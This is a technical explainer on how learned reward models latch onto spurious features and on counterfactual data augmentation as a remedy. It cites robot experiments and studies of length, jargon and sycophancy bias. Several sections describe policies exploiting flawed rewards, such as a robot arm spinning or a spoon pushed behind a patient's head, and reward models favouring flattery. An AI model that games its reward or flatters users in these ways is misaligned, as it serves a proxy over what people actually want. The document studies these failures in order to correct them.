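# Counterfactual data augmentation and disambiguating queries against reward misidentification

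## How a reward learned from comparisons comes to depend on the wrong feature

A reward model is a function that scores behaviour or text. Developers fit it to human comparisons instead of writing it by hand. People compare two answers from a chatbot, or two recordings of a robot, and choose the one they prefer. A learning algorithm adjusts the function until its scores agree with these choices. Reinforcement learning, which improves a system by trial and error, then trains the chatbot or robot to earn higher scores. The method is popular because judging behaviour is easier than specifying it. Hardly anyone can write a formula for feeding a patient gently, but most people can tell which of two attempts went better.

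A reward model can agree with almost every choice people make between examples and still depend on the wrong property of those examples. In this failure, called reward misidentification, the learned reward has low test error on comparisons but produces poor behaviour when a system optimizes it. Some remedies change the data by adding pairs of examples, or questions for the people who judge, in which the right property varies separately from the wrong one. Whether these remedies help depends on what caused the error.

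### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(B preferred to A) = exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(B) − r(A)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a robot, the score of a recording is the sum of the scores of its successive moments. Two options with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so comparisons can never fix the absolute level of a reward. For language models, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note, one can add any amount that depends on the prompt alone without changing a single predicted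 choice.

Fitting the model means finding the parameters θ that make the recorded choices most probable. The likelihood is a product over all comparisons:

L(θ) = ∏ σ(r_θ(winner) − r_θ(loser)).

In practice the algorithm minimizes the negative logarithm of this product. The gradient from each comparison scales with the probability that the current model gives to the wrong answer, so a pair the model already predicts at 95% affects the parameters about a tenth as much as a pair it predicts at 50%. Once any feature predicts the labels well, further training therefore does little to replace it with a better one. The labels don't identify the better feature, because they record which response a person preferred but not why (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026).

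### Causal and spurious features

A causal feature is a property that determines how good a behaviour or response is by the person's standard. A spurious feature correlates with being preferred in the training data but does not make a behaviour or response better.

A person comparing two chatbot answers on how to reset a router chooses the one that solves her problem. That answer is also longer, because a complete explanation takes more words. Over thousands of such choices, length becomes a decent predictor of the label, and a reward model can score well by counting words. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses length as its standard example of an attribute that predicts labels without tracking quality, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen answers in preference datasets.

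Whether a feature such as length is spurious depends on the situation and the standard being applied, and someone has to specify both. On some prompts, people do want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which removing the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on those prompts.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for storing toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always chooses the recording in which the arm picks up the large box. Size is the causal feature and colour the spurious one, but a reward that depends only on colour makes no errors on the training comparisons. If the choice is later between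 a large blue box and a small red one, that reward may score the small red box higher.

### Three robots with accurate rewards and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* as the first systematic study of this failure. They used simulated robot tasks with a known true reward so they could check the learned reward against it. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

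For each task, they recorded 324 runs of a competent controller, with random actions mixed in at levels from none to fully random. All possible pairs of these runs make 52,326 comparisons, which they labeled without error using the true reward. They fitted a small neural network to the comparisons, then trained a new controller, or policy, on the network's scores for a million steps. As a baseline, they trained a second policy on the true reward.

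| Task | Test accuracy on comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Tien and colleagues ruled out a failure of reinforcement learning as the cause of the bad policy by scoring both policies with the learned reward. The bad policy scored higher in all three tasks, with 45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher and 277 against 124 in Feeding, so the optimizer had succeeded in finding behavior that the learned reward scored highly.

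In Reacher, an arm trained on the learned reward folded up and spun. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below an arm on target, but it also gave a slight positive weight to joint speed, because fast states in the training data coincided with somewhat higher reward. Spinning made the joint speed so high that even this small weight added a large reward. Joint angles and speeds play no part in the task's true reward, and when Tien and colleagues removed such non-causal inputs, performance improved drastically. Performance fell almost linearly with the number of these inputs they left in.

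Deleting irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, because the network's error was in how it used the spoon's position relative to the mouth, a causal input that the true reward needs. The true reward penalizes |d|, where d is the spoon's distance in front of the patient's mouth and is negative behind it. Nearly all training runs approach from the front, where d and |d| are equal, and the network learned to penalize d. A reward of −d keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Only examples with the spoon behind the head could have corrected this error.

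These results are limited because a formula, rather than people, supplied the labels. The 52,326 comparisons also came from only 324 runs, so they carry less information than their number suggests. However, with the two larger datasets, the learned reward was roughly correct on Half Cheetah, a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. Preference learning seems to work when one visible feature determines nearly all of the true reward.

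### Cause 1: the two features always coincide

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a causal feature x and a spurious feature z, so that r = w₁x + w₂z. For a comparison in which the options differ by Δx and Δz, the Bradley–Terry model predicts σ(w₁Δx + w₂Δz). If Δx = Δz in every comparison, this is σ((w₁ + w₂)Δx), and the likelihood depends only on the sum of the weights. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) therefore fit equally well, however many comparisons there are. But if the correlation is later reversed, with Δx = 1 and Δz = −1, they give the better option an 88%, 50% and 12% chance of being preferred, respectively. Since the comparisons can't distinguish these rewards, which one is learned depends on side effects of training, such as which feature the network picks up more easily.

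Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated cubes. In one task, the goal was to pick up the larger cube, which was always red during training. Without camera images, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward ordered 98.0% of held-out pairs correctly, but 54.0% after the colours were swapped. With camera images, the figures were 83.3% and 16.7%, so the reward was following colour most of the time. Testing on pairs where the spurious feature goes with the worse option is called a reversed-correlation test. When two features coincide perfectly in training, it is a matter of luck which one the reward learns. In the related task of pushing the larger cube, the reward without images still ordered 98.7% of pairs correctly after the swap.

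Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task, but more comparisons of the same kind barely changed the performance of their baseline methods, as expected from the algebra. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a parallel case in text. They simulated labellers who judge helpfulness on one type of prompt and labellers who judge harmlessness on another, with no overlap. When they swapped which aim went with which type of prompt, all three of their reward models had an accuracy just below 55%.

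New pairs can remove this cause. In principle a few are enough, because any comparison with Δx ≠ Δz provides information that the old set lacked. The source of the old set will never produce such a pair, so someone has to construct it. The alternative is to add information from outside the comparisons, such as the person's stated reason, which Hwang and colleagues use.

### Cause 2: the two features nearly always coincide

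Perfect correlation is rare in practice. Near-perfect correlation leaves the answer in the data but buries it. In linear regression the variance of an estimated weight contains the factor

1 / (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of that feature's variation that the other features predict. Statisticians call it the variance inflation factor, and *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results* (2026) uses it in this form. With two features, R² is the square of their correlation. At a correlation of 0.99 the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.9801), about 50. Fifty times as many comparisons then buy the precision that unrelated features would have given, and 52,326 comparisons are worth about 1,040. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) derives the same factor and points out that the variance can grow without bound on a large dataset through correlation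 alone. One of its real examples, a feature in a set of data on superconductors, has a factor of around 10,000.

If both features take two values equally often, a correlation of 0.99 means that they disagree in 1 comparison out of 200. In a set of 1,000, only five comparisons provide evidence about which feature matters.

The inflation factor is only a guide for reward models. A Bradley–Terry fit with fixed features is a logistic regression, for which the formula holds approximately if one weights each comparison by how uncertain its outcome is. The factor concerns one weight at a time and does not describe how a whole group of features overlaps, a limit that *Multicollinearity diagnosis in generalized linear models* (2026) stresses. A neural network also has to discover the features before it can weigh them, which probably makes the problem worse than the formula predicts. In *Exploring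 and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds, and in three of them the misleading cue held in 90% of training situations. In one, an agent had to fetch a key, and most keys were yellow. Across their benchmark, standard preference learning often ended up rewarding the spurious goal, even though 90% agreement between balanced two-valued features gives a correlation of 0.8 and a seemingly harmless inflation factor below 3.

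The feeding robot's failure seems to fit mostly under this cause, in which informative comparisons are scarce but present. Its success rate rose from 0.06 with 780 comparisons to 0.44 with 7,140 and 0.60 with the full set. In a preliminary trial by Tien and colleagues, fresh comparisons on the new policy's own runs did not remove the error. Adding more ordinary comparisons does help when informative ones are scarce, but each adds very little information. New pairs in which the two features disagree address the scarcity directly, because each is as informative as many ordinary comparisons.

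### Cause 3: the labels favour the spurious feature

We have assumed so far that the labels are correct, but human labels are often biased. The best-documented case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Let b be the weight that the judges give to agreement. As labels accumulate, the estimate of the spurious weight concentrates around b, so it becomes more certain but stays wrong, whereas under the first two causes it was uncertain.

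Checking whether raters agree with one another does not catch a bias they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point about biases that come from shared working conditions, but it holds for any shared taste. Using an AI judge can lead to the same problem. *From Constitutions to Control* fitted a reward to the preferences of the language model Gemma, which judged under the constitution that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The fitted reward gave a positive weight to sycophancy, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, including the four newer ones, though these did much better than the old one.

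Random labelling errors favour no feature, but they make the second cause worse. In the earlier example, only five of 1,000 comparisons were informative. If 3% of the labels are wrong, the same set contains 30 false ones. Tien and colleagues simulated a user who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better run, which mislabelled just under 3% of the pairs. Policy performance fell sharply, while test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. More comparisons appeared to hurt in this setting, even though the share of wrong labels stayed the same. They also simulated a user who systematically gives less weight to the early part of each run, which is closer to the cause described here.

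New pairs correct a bias in the labels only when the new labels come from a different source. If the same judges compare two answers that differ only in flattery, they may well choose the flattering one, and the pair then reinforces the error. Their choice does at least expose the bias, because no other difference could explain it. To correct the reward, someone has to set the label by construction, for example by declaring the two answers equally good, and that person must be right about what people want. *Selective Tie Learning* mentions theoretical work that traces the weight on a spurious feature to two sources, an average bias towards it and its correlation with the causal feature. This matches the distinction between biased labels and the previous causes.

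### Cause 4: the causal feature is missing from the input

If people judge by a feature u that is missing from the reward model's input, and a visible feature z correlates with u, the fitted weight on z includes u's influence. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list it among the obstacles to learning rewards from text. As with biased labels, more data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

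Tien and colleagues hid the food's location from the reward model, while the labels still depended on it. The success rate of the resulting policy fell from 0.973 to 0.040. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task. The reward model had put extra weight on the distance to the mouth, and on a joint angle and two components of the arm's action that are irrelevant to the true reward.

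The Itch Scratching task does not fit neatly into one category. The input contained every low-level quantity that defines a scratch (contact, force and the tool's previous position), but the reward model failed to combine them to recognize one. Larger datasets, larger networks, perfect labels and the removal of distractors did not help. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred, which suggests that a feature the network cannot construct has much the same effect in practice as a missing one.

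When the model's input lacks a feature that people care about, the fix is to add that feature to the input. New comparison pairs alone are not enough, because two runs that differ only in the missing feature look identical to the model, which must give them equal scores whatever the label. New pairs can still break the correlation between the missing feature and its stand-in, so that the model stops relying on the stand-in, though it still cannot account for the missing feature. Queries can also reveal that a feature is missing, if people keep expressing firm preferences between options that the model cannot tell apart.

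### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the error

The standard check on a reward model is to hold out some comparisons from the same source and count how many it orders correctly. This check cannot detect reliance on the wrong feature when the right and wrong features predict the same order for every pair the source can produce. It detects almost nothing when the features rarely disagree. If they disagree in 1 pair out of 200, a reward that follows only the wrong feature loses half a percentage point of accuracy, which is about nine errors in a test set of 1,770 comparisons, the size Tien and colleagues used. When the labels are biased, the held-out labels share the bias, so a reward that has learned it scores higher than one that has not. A missing feature may lower accuracy somewhat, but noisy judges lower it too, and another feature that closely tracks the missing one hides the loss.

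Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and model responses rated on several qualities. They defined the reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two correlated in the training data. Both features causally affect the reward, so the experiment tests whether a model learns the wrong weights rather than whether it relies on an irrelevant feature.

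| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The accuracies in the left-hand column would not raise concern. A gap of about 5 points exists even without any correlation in training, so the correlation accounts only for the widening to about 10. The row for 0.6 is the most important because the two qualities correlate at 0.63 in the unmodified UltraFeedback data.

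Optimization exposes errors in a learned reward because it pushes the policy toward high scores wherever they occur, and they tend to lie outside the training data. Tien and colleagues tracked this effect with a measure of distance between two reward functions that can be calculated over any set of situations. In the feeding task, they compared a reward learned from noisy labels with one learned from perfect labels. The noisy-label reward was closer to the true reward over the training situations (0.136 against 0.165) but further from it over the situations the policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130). Subtracting a penalty for leaving the training data did not help, since the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. In their experiments on noise, reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than models that had reached 98.5% on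 less data.

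## Making pairs that differ in one suspected feature

If two features rarely or never disagree in the data, the most direct remedy is to write examples in which they do. An editor takes an existing response and changes only the suspected feature, as nearly as possible. The original and the edited version form a counterfactual pair. Before the editing, someone has to identify the feature and measure how strongly the reward responds to it. Afterwards, someone has to check the edits, label the pairs, mix them with the original data and retrain. Language models have made the editing easy, and most mistakes now happen in the checking and labelling.

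### Origins in text classification

The method comes from work on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise 2,440 reviews to express the opposite opinion without making unnecessary changes. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 of the original reviews got 80.0% of the original test reviews right but only 51.0% of the revised ones, about what guessing would achieve. When trained on both versions of each review, it got 83.7% of the original test reviews and 87.3% of the revised ones right.

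The first classifier had given weight to words such as "horror" and "romantic", which happened to appear more in bad and good reviews respectively. The revisers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data the words appeared about equally often in good and bad reviews and stopped predicting the label. Accuracy on the original test set was slightly lower with the revisions, at 83.7%, compared with 85.1% for the same classifier trained on an equal number of unrevised reviews.

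Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a limit to this method. In one of their tasks, a classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose the editors always flip the label by changing a verb, so that two children who were eating are now drinking. The classifier learns that verbs matter, but because "two" appears with both labels, it also learns to ignore numbers. It then fails on a test example that changes "two" to "three".

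To measure this, they trained on one type of edit at a time. A classifier trained on inserted words scored 79% on new insertions. On edits involving negation it scored 55%, below the 69% scored by a classifier trained on unedited examples. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, editing only some of the causal features can be worse than editing none. With standardized features, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the causal signal.

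In both studies, the editors changed causal features, which should flip the label. Such edits can also help reward models, but the rest of this section covers edits to a suspected spurious feature. The harm that Joshi and He describe should be milder for these edits, because a causal feature that both versions share drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula and its weight doesn't change. The protection is just as narrow, though, since even a thousand pairs that differ only in length contain no evidence about flattery.

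### Finding a suspect

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, started with five habits of language models that other researchers had noticed: length, structure (answering in lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). To see whether the training data could have taught a reward model to favour these habits, they examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

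Counts like these only identify suspected features. People may have chosen the answers with lists because they like lists, or because writers who bother to use lists also write better answers.

### Measuring the reward's response with RATE

The difference in average reward between responses that have the suspected feature and responses that lack it also reflects other features that differ between the two groups. Using it to measure the feature's effect therefore repeats the mistake the measurement is supposed to detect. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which negative reviews contain more typos, so the difference in average reward between positive and negative reviews includes the effect of the typos.

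One can instead have a language model rewrite each response so that only the feature changes, and compare the scores before and after. The trouble is that the rewriter leaves traces of its own. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Reber and colleagues used, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. Their solution is to rewrite twice and to compare the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite. Let W be 1 if a response y has the feature and 0 if not, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that sets the feature to w. For a response that has the feature, the estimate is

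R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For a response y without the feature, the rewriter first adds the feature and then removes it, and the estimate for that response is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). Averaging these estimates over the dataset gives the estimated effect of the feature on the reward. Both texts in each comparison have passed through the rewriter, so both carry its traces.

The traces cancel exactly, on average, under two assumptions. Write Z for everything the rewriter never changes, such as the topic, and ξ for whatever it may change by accident, such as spelling. The accidental changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, and the reward must be a sum f(W, Z) + g(ξ), with no interaction between the two parts. The expected difference is then

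f(1, Z) + E[g(ξ)] − f(0, Z) − E[g(ξ)] = f(1, Z) − f(0, Z),

which is the effect of the feature alone.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a feature that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated vowel effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites moved further from zero as the share of misspelt words grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

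The assumptions can fail. When the researchers asked for a change of sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewritten question asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Length is probably harder to change in isolation, because lengthening an answer may add facts and shortening it may drop them, so the unintended changes depend on the direction of the rewrite.

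Still, a suspected feature can appear to matter much less when its effect is measured differently. On several leading reward models, length appeared to have a much larger effect when measured by simple averages than by RATE, and Reber and colleagues think that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such averages. They also examined a reward model designed to reduce length bias, among other things. They estimated that the improvement was smaller than it looked, and that the model may have started to penalize complexity.

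### Skew and miscalibration

A reward that responds to length is only wrong if people don't. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore set the reward model's choices beside human ones on the same counterfactual pairs. They used the double rewrite to produce a base version of each answer and a version with more of the feature, and defined two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with more of the feature higher.
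- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from that of the human majority.

The target for miscalibration is zero. The target for skew is the rate at which people choose the version with more of the feature, which may be far from 50%. Both measures are necessary. If the model and the judges each choose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, but never in the same pairs, the skew matches its target even though the miscalibration is 80%.

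The researchers used 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbot answers. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, since a chatbot would otherwise have little to agree with. For vagueness, they used questions about language research. Three people judged each pair, and for vagueness the judges were the researchers.

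On average, four reward models trained on Skywork chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%. The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the models and people disagreed, was low for structure but averaged 39.4% over all five features and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. If the models and people had chosen independently at the rates given for jargon, they would have disagreed on about 49% of pairs, so the models' choices on this feature carried no useful information about people's.

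The researchers also correlated the difference in each feature between the two versions with the choices. The average correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. On the whole, people mildly disliked these features, while the models gave higher scores to answers with more of them. The natural Skywork pairs partly explain the models' preference for jargon. In those pairs, annotators chose the answer with jargon slightly more often than not, perhaps because experts use it. When the edits separated jargon from the rest of the answer, people mostly rejected it.

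The human judgments in these measures are noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement among the three judges as a score in which a unanimous vote counts 1 and a two-to-one vote counts two thirds, so the lowest possible value is 67%. The score for length was 72%, so the judges were unanimous on only about one pair in six. With labels this noisy, a reward model could get its miscalibration for length close to zero only by luck.

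### Editing and checking: one example

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate a length edit with the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" and the answer "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." Their longer version mentions jogging and cycling, recommends at least 30 minutes a day, brings in resistance training, and replaces "stress" with cortisol levels. Because these changes also add new information and a good deal of jargon, a person may prefer the longer version for its length, its information, or its jargon, and a label on the pair would not show which.

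To catch this, a checker can list the claims in each version and compare the lists. The original makes three claims and the edit makes several more, so the pair fails. A second attempt might read: "Regular exercise has several benefits for your health. It improves cardiovascular health, it strengthens muscles, and it also reduces stress." This version has 20 words to the original's 10 and makes the same three specific claims. The checker can pass the two texts on as an unlabeled counterfactual pair for length.

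Some unintended changes are harder to spot. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o was asked to make a review start with a vowel and also changed the writer's girlfriend to an ex-girlfriend. The second rewrite, back to a consonant, kept the ex-girlfriend. If the original and the first rewrite became a training pair, its label would apply to the breakup as well as the first letter. Because both rewrites contain the error, they still differ almost only in the intended feature. This is a reason to use two rewrites for training pairs as well as test pairs.

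Another reason is that models can recognize edited text. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT, a language model from 2018, could tell original film reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time. If the edited response loses in every new pair, the reward model can lower its loss by penalizing the editor's style, without learning anything about the feature.

How thorough the check should be depends on who does it. Kaushik and colleagues had three further workers judge every edited sentence pair in their second task, and discarded about 9% of the data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) filtered their edits with a classifier that predicts whether two responses have the same content. It rejected under 1%. But they trained the classifier on the same edits and took its labels from the instruction given to the editor. A classifier trained this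 way mostly learns to recognize which instruction produced a pair. It is poorly suited to detecting when the editor failed to follow the instruction, so the low rejection rate is weak evidence that the edits are good.

### Choosing the label

There are three ways to label the exercise pair. One can call it a tie, declare the shorter version better, or ask people.

A tie label is right only if the feature makes no difference to quality, because it pulls the reward model's weight on that feature towards zero. If readers dislike padding, for example, a tie trains the model not to penalise it. A tie can also train the model not to reward useful information, if the edit added some by accident.

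A strict preference for the version with less of the feature is a stronger label than a tie. Let g be the reward of the version with more of the feature minus the reward of the other. The loss on the pair is −log σ(−g), and its slope in g is σ(g). When the version with more of the feature scores one point higher, the slope is 0.73. When the two score equally, the slope is still 0.50, so training continues past equality and builds up a penalty on the feature. People want that penalty for vague answers to a technical question, but for a neutral feature it replaces one bias with the opposite one.

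The strict label does the most damage when people value the feature in some contexts. Lists are useful in instructions for resetting a router but out of place in a letter of condolence. A reward model trained only on pairs in which the list loses will score lists lower in both. One could limit the strict label to prompts where the feature is out of place. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o detect lists in the training data, they also had it judge whether the query called for one, so this rule would need no extra information.

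Fresh human judgements reflect context automatically, but they don't correct a bias that the judges share, such as a liking for flattery. In the same study, people chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so their labels would have done little to discourage sycophancy. Human judgements are also expensive and, for length at least, close to random on many pairs, so each pair requires paying for several judgements.

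For the exercise pair, a tie is correct if only the information counts, and the strict label is correct if the reader's time counts too. Data can't settle which standard to use. Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tried ties or fresh human labels on their training pairs, so their results show how well strict labels work, but not whether another choice would have worked better.

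### Retraining against five features

To make training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected Skywork comparisons in which neither response showed the feature. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add it, and the chosen response remained the winner. The two responses already differed in other ways, so each pair differs in more than the added feature. In the notation of the previous section, the winner is better by Δx and the loser has Δz more of the spurious feature, so the model predicts the label with probability σ(w₁Δx − w₂Δz). Training can raise this probability by increasing w₁, the weight on quality, or by reducing w₂, the weight on the feature.

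The advantage is that the label is fairly safe, because annotators had already preferred the winner and added jargon would have to improve the loser a lot to overturn that preference. The disadvantage is that the feature appears only on the losing side. For structure and jargon, the researchers therefore added 250 ordinary examples in which the feature occurred about as often as in the original data.

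| Feature | New pairs | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Nearly all of the drop in miscalibration came from jargon and vagueness. For the other three features, the interval includes zero, and about 100 test pairs per feature are too few to tell whether agreement with people got better or worse.

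Miscalibration increased for structure and sycophancy. Before retraining, the models chose structured answers about as often as people did, so there was no excess to remove. The strict label pushed them below the human rate, and miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, as one would expect from penalizing a feature that people like. For sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, but this may not be a failure. The reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and retraining lowered the rate further. Miscalibration is measured against the human majority's choices, so if people choose flattery against their own standard, a better reward model will disagree with them more and score worse.

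Training once on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness worked about as well as training on each feature separately. The skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human 20.9%. For length it fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human 33.7%. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, dropped by about 0.9% on average after the combined training and hardly changed after training on single features. The researchers did not train a policy on the repaired rewards, so their results leave open whether the reward models now rely on some other feature, a kind of error that may only show up under optimization.

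### Retraining against length

Kim and colleagues studied only length, on a much larger scale, and did train policies. They started from a public set of 699,000 comparisons and sorted responses into five length classes, from under 41 tokens (words or parts of words) to more than 377. They then sampled 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was in a longer class than the rejected one. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote about 945,000 variants of these responses. Half changed the length while keeping the content, by adding or removing filler, repetition and redundant phrases. The rest dropped details or swapped facts without changing the length.

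Kim and colleagues used the first kind to find biased comparisons. Suppose a reward model scores a long response A above a shorter response B. Let A′ be a variant with the content of A and the length of B. If the model scores B above A′, its preference has flipped although the content of A and A′ is supposedly the same. Kim and colleagues called a comparison length-biased if more than half of its variants caused a flip. With the small language model OpenLLaMA-3B as the scorer, 47% of the comparisons were length-biased.

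For each biased comparison, they added pairs in which B beats A′. They also added pairs in which A beats A″, a variant with the same length as A but altered content. This gave 412,286 training pairs.

Both labels are questionable. A flip doesn't prove that B has the better content, as the first label assumes, because A′ may have lost something when it was shortened, or the scorer may be wrong. Human or automated judges had originally preferred A, and the rule overrides them because a model was inconsistent. The second label assumes that altered content is worse. But one of the editing instructions is to elaborate, and in a printed example about a singer's albums, the elaborated version names a hit song from each of two albums, which many readers would call an improvement.

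The main test used Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred the clearly shorter answer. The original reward model ordered 24.9% of these correctly. After full retraining it ordered 49.3% correctly, and a reward model trained on the new pairs from the start ordered 50.8% correctly. Both models had lost the preference for length, but their accuracy was about chance, so they had not learned what people liked about the shorter answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench was near 50% before and after. On its easy chat comparisons, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, presumably because the original model had relied on length there.

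The algebra in the previous section suggests an explanation. The two responses in every training pair have about the same length, so Δz is near zero, and so is the gradient on the length weight. Training on these pairs doesn't teach a reward model to rely on length, but it doesn't directly correct a model that already does. A new reward model therefore never acquires the bias, and a biased one may lose it if all its parameters are retrained. When Kim and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, accuracy on the Chatbot Arena pairs stayed at 24.8%. Pairs like the exercise example, which differ in length but not content, would have changed the length weight directly.

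The policies did better than expected from these figures. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the policy trained on the original reward won 28.5% of comparisons, or 19.0% after a statistical correction for length. Policies trained on the two fully retrained rewards won 31% to 33%, or 36% to 37% after the correction, and their answers were about half as long. When two newer models replaced Llama 2 as the reference, all the win rates were lower, but the order was the same.

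A policy seems unlikely to learn much about content from rewards that perform at chance on standard tests. Shorter answers alone don't seem to explain the gain, since a policy trained with ODIN, an earlier method against length bias, wrote equally short answers and won only 12% after the correction. However, the researchers trained that policy with different software and settings. There is strong evidence that the new pairs make answers shorter, but less that they make them better.

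### Costs

| Cost | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons | 500 to 1,000 per feature | 412,286 for one feature |
| New human labels | None for training, 300 judgements per feature for measurement | None |
| Model calls | One rewrite per training pair, plus calls to detect the feature and write test pairs | About 945,000 rewrites, plus filtering and scoring |
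| Extra training | Three passes, small set of added parameters | Up to three passes, all parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model |

Model calls are the cheapest item. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, or little more than a dollar per thousand rewrites. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.65 per revised review, or $650 per thousand, and each revision took about five minutes. Only human judgements can show whether people like the suspected feature. At the $1.00 per judgement that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid, three judgements on each of 100 pairs cost $300 per feature, which is more than the rewrites for the training pairs cost. Reading the edits for accidental changes also takes time, but neither reward study reports how much.

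Single-feature editing works when the suspected feature always or nearly always coincided with the causal one. It also works against biased labels if someone sets the new labels by construction. It cannot supply a causal feature that is missing from the input, and someone has to identify the suspected feature before anyone can edit it.

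## Augmenting the data when the spurious features are not known

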